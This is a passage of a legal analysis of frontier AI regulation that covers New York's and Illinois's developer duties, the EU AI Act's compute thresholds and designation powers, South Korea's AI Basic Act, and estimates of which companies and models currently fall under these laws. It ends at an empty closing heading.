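Section 1428, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This is the closest the act comes to a licence, but the section gives the regulator no power to judge whether a model is safe enough and no grounds for rejecting a complete statement.

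The statement must give the developer's names and addresses and three contacts for official inquiries. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has owned that much in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer need only list owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or other reported information changes materially.

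A developer that does not file, or files false information and does not correct it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 over a full year, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. The penalty clause refers to any person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. The term presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, because the rest of the section requires only those developers to file.

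EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the DFS opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The portal belongs to the department's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, which will also receive incident reports. Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit on 17 November to bring cases under the act. EconoTimes describes the duty to register in the statute's own terms and gives no further test for which companies are large, so each company has to apply the definitions to itself.

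The deadline is awkward for a developer close to the revenue threshold because on 1 January 2027 the "preceding calendar year" is 2026, which will have ended the day before. A company with revenue of $495 million by mid-December may not know whether it counts as large until its accountants finish the year's figures. The act gives it no extra time, so the safe course is to file anyway.

The office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. The list will show which companies consider themselves covered, but it won't include smaller frontier developers, which don't have to register. The state may first learn of a smaller developer from a transparency report or an incident.

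### Who the Illinois act binds

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, as the third state law of its kind and part of an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws substantially harmonised and argues that they set a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate nationwide. "Harmonised" is the better description of who the laws cover. They differ mainly in the duties they impose, such as the audits that only Illinois requires.

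Law firms describe the act's scope differently. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes the transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties as obligations of "large frontier developers". Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the act applies to developers of frontier models and places most obligations on the large ones.

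The Illinois General Assembly's enacted text supports Greenberg Traurig's reading. It requires "a frontier developer" to publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents and comply with the whistleblower protections, and none of those provisions mentions revenue. The requirements for the framework, audits and disclosure statement apply only to "a large frontier developer". McDermott's summary more closely describes who can be fined, since the main civil penalties apply only to large developers.

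Illinois also changed some of the wording it took from California. The table compares the scope and registration provisions that differ among the three states.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model, or has begun to and intends to use enough compute | Same as California | "Trains, or initiates the training of," a frontier model |
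| Sharing that is not deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same as California | Mainly for researching, developing or evaluating the model |
| Link to the state | No general test | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Test for the disclosure statement only |
| University exemption | None | AI research at New York institutions, and Empire AI | None |
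| Disclosure statement from large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |

Unlike California's definition of a frontier developer, the Illinois definition doesn't mention intention. A company one week into a training run planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations is clearly a frontier developer in California. In Illinois, it depends on whether the company has "initiated the training of" a frontier model while the model is still far below the threshold. It probably has, since that phrase would otherwise have no effect. The company's plans would then be the obvious evidence of what it had started to train.

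Because "trains" is in the present tense, a company that finished its only frontier model in 2025 and now just sells access to it might claim that it no longer trains one. That argument is weak because a large developer must keep each audit report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, which makes little sense if its duties stop when training does.

The extra word "researching" could matter to academics. If a developer gives a university access to an unreleased model mainly so that its scientists can study the model, Illinois does not count this as deployment, and no transparency report is triggered. In California and New York, the developer would have to argue that the study was a form of evaluation. The exception covers research on the model itself, so giving chemists access to help with their chemistry would still be deployment.

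Illinois has no counterpart to New York's section 1425. Illinois's disclosure rule applies to a large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model wholly or partly in the state, but the other duties have no stated territorial limit. Courts often presume that a state's laws do not govern conduct entirely outside it, so a developer with no link to Illinois would have a reasonable defence. The act also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago, for example, cannot set a lower threshold.

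A developer may eventually be able to satisfy the Illinois act by complying with a federal law. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act, can accept a federal law only if its incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and it requires comparable independent audits. New York has a similar option, but it covers only incident reports and has no audit condition. In both states, a developer that chooses this option is still covered by the state act, and violates it by failing to meet the federal standard.

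### When the Illinois duties begin

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or begin audits until 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start in 2027. The requirements for transparency reports and incident reports also start then, since the act sets no later date for them.

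In 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the risk assessments made under its framework, a year before the state requires the developer to have a framework. This should cause little trouble, because the developer will normally already need one in California and New York. Illinois adds a requirement that the summaries be machine-readable.

The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company "first qualifies as a large frontier developer", whichever is later. A frontier developer whose sales pass $500 million in June first qualifies the following January. A company that already has the revenue can also qualify mid-year, when it begins training its first frontier model.

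| Company | First qualifies as large | Audit duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in 2026 | By 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier developer that first passes $500 million during 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 31 March 2028 |
| Frontier developer that first passes $500 million during 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 April 2029 |
| Retailer with $40 billion in revenue that begins its first frontier training run on 1 June 2028 | 1 June 2028 | 30 August 2028 |

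The 90 days apply only to audits. From 2028, a company that becomes large must have a published framework immediately, so the auditor will have one to check. The word "first" also means a company gets the 90 days only once. If its revenue falls below $500 million for a year and then recovers, the audit duty returns on the day it qualifies again.

The act is less clear about what the company must have done by the end of the 90 days. It requires the company to "annually retain" an independent auditor from that date, which could mean hiring one by then or at some point in the following 12 months. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Once the company receives the report, it has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

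The audit covers the section of the act on the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal-use risks and the ban on false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check directly whether the company reported every incident on time. The auditor would still look at how the company identifies and responds to incidents, because the company must describe that process in its framework and follow it.

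## The European Union and South Korea: a lower threshold and a power to designate

The EU's AI Act covers many more models than the American state laws. Its basic duties begin at roughly 10^23 operations and its heavier duties at 10^25, which are a thousandth and a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test, so companies that train similar models have the same status regardless of their size. Its compute thresholds are also less final, because a company can argue that a model above 10^25 should be exempt from the stricter category, and the European Commission, which enforces these rules, can place a model below 10^25 in it. South Korea uses 10^26, like the American states.

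### General-purpose models

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems or applications. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. It resembles SB 53's definition of a foundation model but does not require broad training data.

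This wording makes it hard to tell whether a mid-sized model qualifies, so the European Commission added a numerical test. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model should normally count if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset, and the Act's preamble treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality. Parameters alone can mislead, however. One of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold, while another has only 600 million and exceeds it, because its developer trained it on 11 times as many tokens:

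6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22

6 × 0.6 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12 ≈ 1.3 × 10^23

The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its smallest reference models, which universities and non-profits had trained only for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

The numerical test is only a guide. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it can do only one kind of task, and an exceptionally versatile model can qualify without meeting it. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

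| Model | Training compute | Passes the numerical test | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Language model with a narrow range of abilities | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Music generation from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Weather modelling | 10^24 | No | No |

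The chess and weather models fail the test because they do not produce the right type of output, and a model that only produced robot movements would fail for the same reason. The Commission treats a model that increases image resolution as passing because it can generate images, although the test refers to images generated from text. It still concludes that such a model is too narrow to be general-purpose.

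The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that departs from them will probably have to defend its reading of the Act.

### Providers and the EU market

The duties fall on a model's "provider", which develops the model or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider can be a public authority, whereas New York's act covers only nongovernmental organisations. A provider can also be based anywhere in the world, and it can offer the model free of charge as long as it does so in the course of a commercial activity.

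Every provider must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

Placing a model on the market includes selling access to it, posting it for download or putting it in a chatbot. The European Commission also includes internal use if the model supports a process that is essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that never released a model but used it to run a service for European customers could therefore be a provider.

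A developer can stay outside the Act by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider. New York's act has no such rule, so blocking downloads might not have protected the French company in the earlier example.

### The presumption of systemic risk

The stricter category covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs in it if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The law presumes a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total (the European Commission's *Article 51* gives the current text).

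Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Systemic risks include more than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside cybersecurity and loss of human control.

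The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The deadline can fall before training starts because, under the guidelines, providers should estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run. A company whose estimate is 2.3 × 10^25 must report that figure and explain how it reached it. If the estimate is 9 × 10^24, the company need not notify yet, but it must keep tracking the total, including any training it does after release.

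Along with the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply test results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts of its performance. The European Commission advises including details such as the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the tools it is expected to use.

A provider cannot escape the category by promising to filter dangerous requests, because the Commission regards filtering as a way of managing a risk that still exists. The provider's best argument is usually that its model is well behind the leaders. The comparison is with "the most advanced models," which improve over time, so the same model may be easier to exempt in 2027 than it would have been in 2025. The Commission will also consider how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25.

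All duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the stricter duties end when the provider receives the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. California has no comparable procedure.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 operations if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. None of the three state laws gives officials a similar power over a model below 10^26.

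An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the amount of compute. The Commission can also judge compute from the cost, length or energy use of training (SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024)). The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment, so a model does not have to meet every criterion. A model's impact can count as well as its capabilities, so a widely used model could be a candidate even if it is not among the most capable.

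The stricter duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. The provider can request a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

The Commission can also designate a model whose provider crossed 10^25 and failed to notify. The duties then date back to when the model met the legal condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for the failure to notify.

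### Which compute counts

The EU has answered many of the questions about counting compute that the state laws leave open. For the 10^25 threshold, the general rule is that a provider should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table shows how the European Commission applies this rule.

| Use of computing | Counts toward 10^25 |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
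| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including discarded data |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Testing and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

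The state laws expressly settle only the first row. Synthetic data is the most important of the others because it can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on pretraining. It then uses an existing model with 500 billion active parameters to write 3 trillion tokens of training material, and keeps the best tenth. Generating text requires only the forward pass, at about two operations per parameter per token:

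2 × 5 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^24

All of that counts, including the nine-tenths that the developer threw away, so the total is already 1.1 × 10^25 before the model trains on any of the new material. A developer in California that did the same thing at ten times the scale could reasonably argue that its total was still 8 × 10^25, below the state's threshold.

For a distilled model, the EU does not count the compute used to train the teacher, but it apparently does count the compute used to run the teacher to produce private training data. For a large teacher, producing the data normally takes only a small share of the combined compute. The EU's count can therefore leave out much of the compute behind a distilled model, and the main remedy is the power to designate.

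Synthetic data matters only at the higher threshold. For the 10^23 test, the Commission counts just the compute that directly updates the model's weights.

The EU also takes a broader view of what counts as a single model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, then makes a coding version and a medical version with another 1.5 × 10^24 each. In the equivalent case in California, the natural reading was that each version has its own total. In the EU, the two versions may be one model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25, although the guidelines do not work through this case.

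A company's estimate can be off by up to 30%, provided that it reflects the company's best judgement and the company documents its assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a much tighter margin of 5% for approximations. The 30% margin does not raise the threshold, so a company whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 still has to notify.

### Open-weight models

Providers of some open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also do not need to appoint a representative there. They all still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data.

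The exemption requires more than open weights. The provider must also publish information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires companies with more than a certain number of monthly users to seek separate permission. The licence may include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights.

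The provider cannot charge for the model either. The European Commission treats some indirect arrangements as charging, such as offering the model only on the provider's own website and showing advertisements to its users. The provider may sell optional technical support.

None of this helps a provider whose model has systemic risk. It owes every duty, however open the licence.

### A small company at 2 × 10^25

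A hypothetical company with 40 employees and €5 million in yearly revenue plans to train a language model using 2 × 10^25 operations and release it under a free licence. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, the computing would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. In the United States, the company would have no duties under the three state laws, because 2 × 10^25 operations is a fifth of their threshold.

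In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of making its plan, and the presumption puts its model in the same category as those of the largest AI companies. The free licence makes no difference at this stage. The company's best course is to include forecasts showing that its model will fall well short of the leading ones. If the Commission agrees, the model returns to the basic tier and the open-source exemption applies again, so the company needs only the copyright policy and the training summary.

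If the Commission disagrees, the company has to meet all the duties for systemic-risk models. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, 3% is €150,000, so the maximum is €15 million, or three years' revenue. The Commission would have to consider the circumstances before imposing a fine close to that amount. Still, the lack of a revenue test clearly burdens companies of this kind the most.

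### The position in December 2026

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines began (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

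Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The newsletter also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, who complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute. The complaint is fair, since the presumption works only if companies report their compute totals honestly or the Commission can determine them itself.

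The 10^25 threshold has not changed, although the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany had pressed for a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, however, the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The July 2025 guidelines were still current in May.

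The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's page on the article that sets this requirement does not link to a list, and it is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The act has separate rules for generative AI, "high-impact" AI in sensitive areas such as recruitment and lending, and "high-performance" AI, the category closest to frontier models.

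A high-performance system is one trained with at least 10^26 operations in total. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) takes this figure from the science ministry's legislative notice for the decree. Cooley says only that operators of such systems "may" have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report to the government, so passing the compute threshold might not be enough by itself to trigger these duties. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that the act gives little detail about whom each duty binds and leaves much of that to the decree and the ministry's guidelines.

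South Korea's compute threshold applies to AI systems, and Cooley's account does not mention a requirement that they be general-purpose. On that wording alone, a chess program trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a high-performance system there, although it would not be a foundation model in California or a general-purpose model in the EU. In practice, only the few developers that train very large general-purpose models reach the threshold.

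The act applies both to companies that develop and provide AI and to companies that offer products or services using someone else's AI, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. For example, a Korean bank that used a foreign company's frontier model to screen loans could have duties under the high-impact rules. The safety duties for high-performance AI are in a different article, and a single system can fall under both sets of rules, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

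The compute threshold has no revenue test. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, lists size thresholds for foreign providers: one trillion won (about $700 million) in annual revenue, 10 billion won from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. A foreign company could meet one of these without having trained a system with 10^26 operations, so these thresholds do not determine who owes the safety duties.

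*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials called the law's safety requirements for frontier AI a world first. That claim is doubtful because the EU's duties for systemic-risk models had applied for more than five months by then, although the Commission could not yet enforce them. South Korea may also take time to impose penalties. In September 2025, the ministry planned a guidance period before any fines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

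## Which companies and models are covered now

The state laws clearly cover OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and very probably Google and Meta. For most other companies, there is too little public evidence to say. Revenue is easy to establish for the biggest firms, so most of the doubt is about whether they meet the compute test. The best evidence is usually a company's own statement about its legal status, followed by outside estimates of how much compute it has used. These conclusions are for California, where the law is already in force, but they should mostly apply in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027.

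### What companies say about themselves

California's SB 53 requires a framework only from large frontier developers, so a company that publishes one to comply with the act is in effect accepting that it is a large frontier developer. Anthropic did this in December 2025 with its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it keeps separate from its older, voluntary safety policy. The same month, xAI (2025) published a framework and stated that it complied with the act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework meant to show how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

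OpenAI appears to accept that SB 53 applies to it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused the company of violating the act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI responded that it believed it was in compliance, not that the act didn't cover it. The state would not confirm or deny an investigation.

A company's framework is weaker evidence that American law covers the company if it could have been written for another law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that Google DeepMind and Meta were among five developers that published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The EU's heavier duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so a company might need a framework in Europe for a model below the American threshold.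 When xAI (2026) updated its framework in June, it adopted the EU code's terms and did not name SB 53. This doesn't affect xAI's status in California, which depends on the models it has trained.

Voluntary policies are weaker still. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. They include Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, but also much smaller developers such as Magic, a coding start-up. Companies began adopting these policies in 2023, two years before any state had a frontier AI law. The list does not include any Chinese developers or the French AI company Mistral.

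### Estimates of training compute

Epoch AI has compiled a list of models that probably used more than 10^25 operations, by checking new releases, benchmark rankings and popular open-weight models. The list has 33 models and runs to about mid-2025. Some of its estimates are:

| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
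| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | High, but preliminary because training was unfinished |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No figure, but probably above 10^25 | Speculative |

Grok-3 is the only model for which there is firm evidence of training with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so it may or may not exceed the threshold. Epoch AI found no audio, biology or game-playing model above 10^25, so the chess program in the earlier examples is still hypothetical.

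Several of these figures are for models released in 2024, and training runs have grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes in its median forecast that the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 45-fold in two and a half years. If Mistral had kept pace, its largest model would now have taken about 9.5 × 10^26 operations to train. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, and the same growth from there would give 3.6 × 10^26.

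Either company could be covered despite its old figures, but this doesn't show that it is, because few companies can increase their spending that quickly. DeepSeek-V2, also from 2024, used 1.0 × 10^24 operations. Even at the same generous growth rate, DeepSeek would have reached 4.5 × 10^25, less than half the threshold.

The list gives no compute figures for Google's models, but the company's resources make it a strong candidate for coverage. Epoch AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta as the best-resourced frontier developers.

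### Company by company

In the table below, "covered" means that a company has passed the compute threshold, according to its own statements or a firm estimate. "Not covered" means that the company is well below the threshold according to public evidence, though an undisclosed training run could put it over.

| Company | Status | Revenue above $500 million | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covered | Yes | Says it complies with SB 53; published a framework aligned with the act |
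| Anthropic | Covered | Yes | Published a compliance framework for SB 53 |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Covered | Yes | xAI stated that it complied; Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Google | Probably covered | Yes | Updated its framework in 2026; among the best-resourced developers |
| Meta | Probably covered | Yes | Updated its framework in 2026; already at half the threshold in mid-2025 |
| Microsoft | Uncertain | Yes | Voluntary policy, but no estimate for its own models on Epoch AI's list |
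| Amazon | Uncertain | Yes | Voluntary policy, but no estimate for its own models on Epoch AI's list |
| Alibaba | Uncertain | Yes | Below the threshold in 2024, but has the money to pass it |
| Moonshot | Uncertain | Unclear | No model on Epoch AI's list; has raised large sums since |
| DeepSeek | Not covered | Unclear | Below the threshold in October 2025, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins |
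| Mistral | Uncertain | Unclear | At a fifth of the threshold in 2024 |
| Zhipu, a well-funded laboratory with little revenue | Uncertain | No | At about a third of the threshold in 2024 |

Microsoft and Amazon both rent out computing power and sell access to other companies' models. Neither activity makes them frontier developers, because the definition depends on who trained the model. To qualify, each would have to train a model of its own using more than 10^26 operations.

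Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, could fall in the lower tier. Fortune (2026) reported in April that it had revenue of about $105 million and losses of $680 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the computing for a frontier model would have cost about a tenth of that loss. If Zhipu has trained such a model, it has only the basic duties. Its revenue had more than doubled in a year, and at that rate it would pass $500 million within about two more years.

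### How many models are above 10^26

Published guides to SB 53 disagree about how many models it covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at zero and describes the threshold as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that outside analysts believed a few models had passed the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, counts three.

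The Brookings figure is wrong. By February 2025, Grok-3 had used more than four times the threshold compute, and even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about a fifth of it. Brookings also estimates that the act covers five to eight companies, which is hard to reconcile with there being no frontier models. Its named examples include Microsoft, despite weak evidence that the act covers it, and omit xAI, which has the strongest evidence of coverage.

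Epoch AI estimates that two models on its list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were trained with more than 10^26 operations. GPT-4.5 would be a third if its true compute were 1.6 times the estimate. That is within the margin of error, so the difference between two models and three is less important.

Epoch AI's forecast, published in May 2025, starts by projecting the size of the largest training run each year from spending on hardware, chip prices and the length of training. It then assumes that other models are spread out below the largest one in much the same pattern as in 2010–2024. Finally, it draws a sample of models from that distribution and counts those above each threshold. The results for 10^26 depend heavily on investment:

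| Scenario | Models by the start of 2027 | Models by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off and one or two developers dominate | About 10 | 61 |
| Past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads to many developers | About 80 | 528 |

The middle scenario also had about 10 models above the threshold by 2026. Epoch AI's list had two such models in mid-2025, but it gives no compute figure for several others and ends too early to test the forecast for 2027. For the total to reach 30, the five best-resourced developers would need to have released an average of six such models each. That is plausible for companies that release several large models a year, but only if most of those models come from separate training runs.

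The forecast also counts models differently from the laws. It includes only notable, publicly known models, whereas an unreleased model can be a frontier model under all three acts. The forecast treats a base model and the versions trained from it as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once, but a developer might have to publish a separate transparency report for each version. There could therefore be far more reports than models in the forecast, even if only a few companies write them.

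If the largest training runs have kept growing 4.6-fold a year since Grok-3, they will reach almost 10^28 operations in early 2027. A model just above the legal threshold would then have about a hundredth of the compute of the largest one, and the term "frontier model" would fit it poorly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a separate forecast, projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

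### How the affiliate rule works for xAI and Cursor

xAI's own annualized revenue was about $100 million in late 2024, according to *xAI (company)*. On that revenue alone, xAI would have been in the lower tier despite having trained Grok-3. But the revenue test also counts affiliates, and by the time SB 53 took effect, xAI owned the social network X, whose revenue was well above $500 million.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, according to AgentWiki's *xAI and Grok*. The purchase settled that xAI belongs in the upper tier, but xAI was probably there already. Even leaving aside X's revenue, SpaceX's revenue probably already counted toward xAI's total, because Elon Musk controlled both companies, and companies under common control are affiliates even if neither owns the other. xAI published a framework in December 2025, before the purchase, which fits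 this reading.

The duties still belong to the company that trained the model. xAI LLC, the SpaceX subsidiary that trained Grok, issued the June 2026 framework. Training Grok does not make SpaceX's rocket business a frontier developer, but the rocket business's revenue determines which duties xAI has. If SpaceX moved the next training run to a new company with no sales, that company would be a large frontier developer from the first day of training, because SpaceX's revenue would count toward the threshold.

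SpaceX has also bought Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, and renamed the tool Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (December 2026). Cursor is now an affiliate of xAI. Its revenue makes no difference to xAI, which was already in the upper tier, and xAI's models do not make Cursor a frontier developer. But if Cursor trains a frontier model itself, it will have every duty in the act, whatever its own sales are. (Its Composer 2 model was built on Moonshot's Kimi, as Fortune (2026) reported, which raises the separate question of how the laws treat modified models.)

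An acquisition matters more for a company near the revenue threshold. Suppose that in March 2027 a frontier developer with 2026 revenue of $450 million completes its purchase of an app company with 2026 revenue of $60 million. If the app company's 2026 revenue counts, the total is $510 million and the developer becomes a large frontier developer on the day of the purchase. If only the app company's revenue after the purchase counts, the developer stays in the lower tier until at least January 2028. SB 53 refers to the revenue that a developer "together with its affiliates" had in the preceding year, which does not settle whether an affiliate's revenue from before the purchase is included.

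It is also unclear how to treat sales within a corporate group. A laboratory might earn $250 million by selling its services to a parent company that has outside revenue of $300 million. Adding the two figures gives $550 million, but consolidated accounts would leave out the internal payment and show $300 million.

Brookings notes a concern that companies might organise themselves to keep their revenue below $500 million. The affiliate rule makes this difficult. A developer with revenue of $600 million cannot avoid the upper tier by moving its sales business into a separate company, because the two would still have the same owner.

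### Young laboratories with large backers

A new laboratory controlled by a large company enters the upper tier when it begins training a frontier model. An independent laboratory that does the same work with $2 billion from investors has only the basic duties, even though it may have as much to spend.

Large minority investors are harder to classify because SB 53 defines an affiliate by control but doesn't say what percentage of shares amounts to control. Alibaba is one of Moonshot's main backers, according to Fortune, but an investment alone does not make it an affiliate. If Alibaba could direct Moonshot's decisions, for example through voting rights or a contract, its revenue would count and Moonshot would be a large frontier developer as soon as it met the compute test. Otherwise, only the revenue of Moonshot and any other affiliates would count.

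### Compute split between affiliates

The laws combine a developer's revenue with its affiliates' but do not expressly combine their compute. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) likewise mentions affiliates only in its account of the revenue test. The difference usually has no effect because one company does all the training, but it could matter if affiliates divided the training among themselves.

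On a literal reading of the California and New York laws, a corporate group could have a frontier model without a frontier developer. Both states define a frontier developer as a person that has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. Suppose one subsidiary pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, and a sister company then adds 5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 alone.

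California would have good arguments that a company can't avoid SB 53 by splitting training between subsidiaries. If the parent company planned and paid for both stages, it arguably trained the model through its subsidiaries and intended to use the full amount of compute. The instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally would also support the state's case. The company's argument would be weaker in Illinois, where the definition covers anyone who trains a frontier model and does not separately require that person to have used 10^26 operations. A group that split its training to avoid the law would take a considerable risk, and its internal plans would be the obvious evidence against it.

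### Why outsiders often cannot tell

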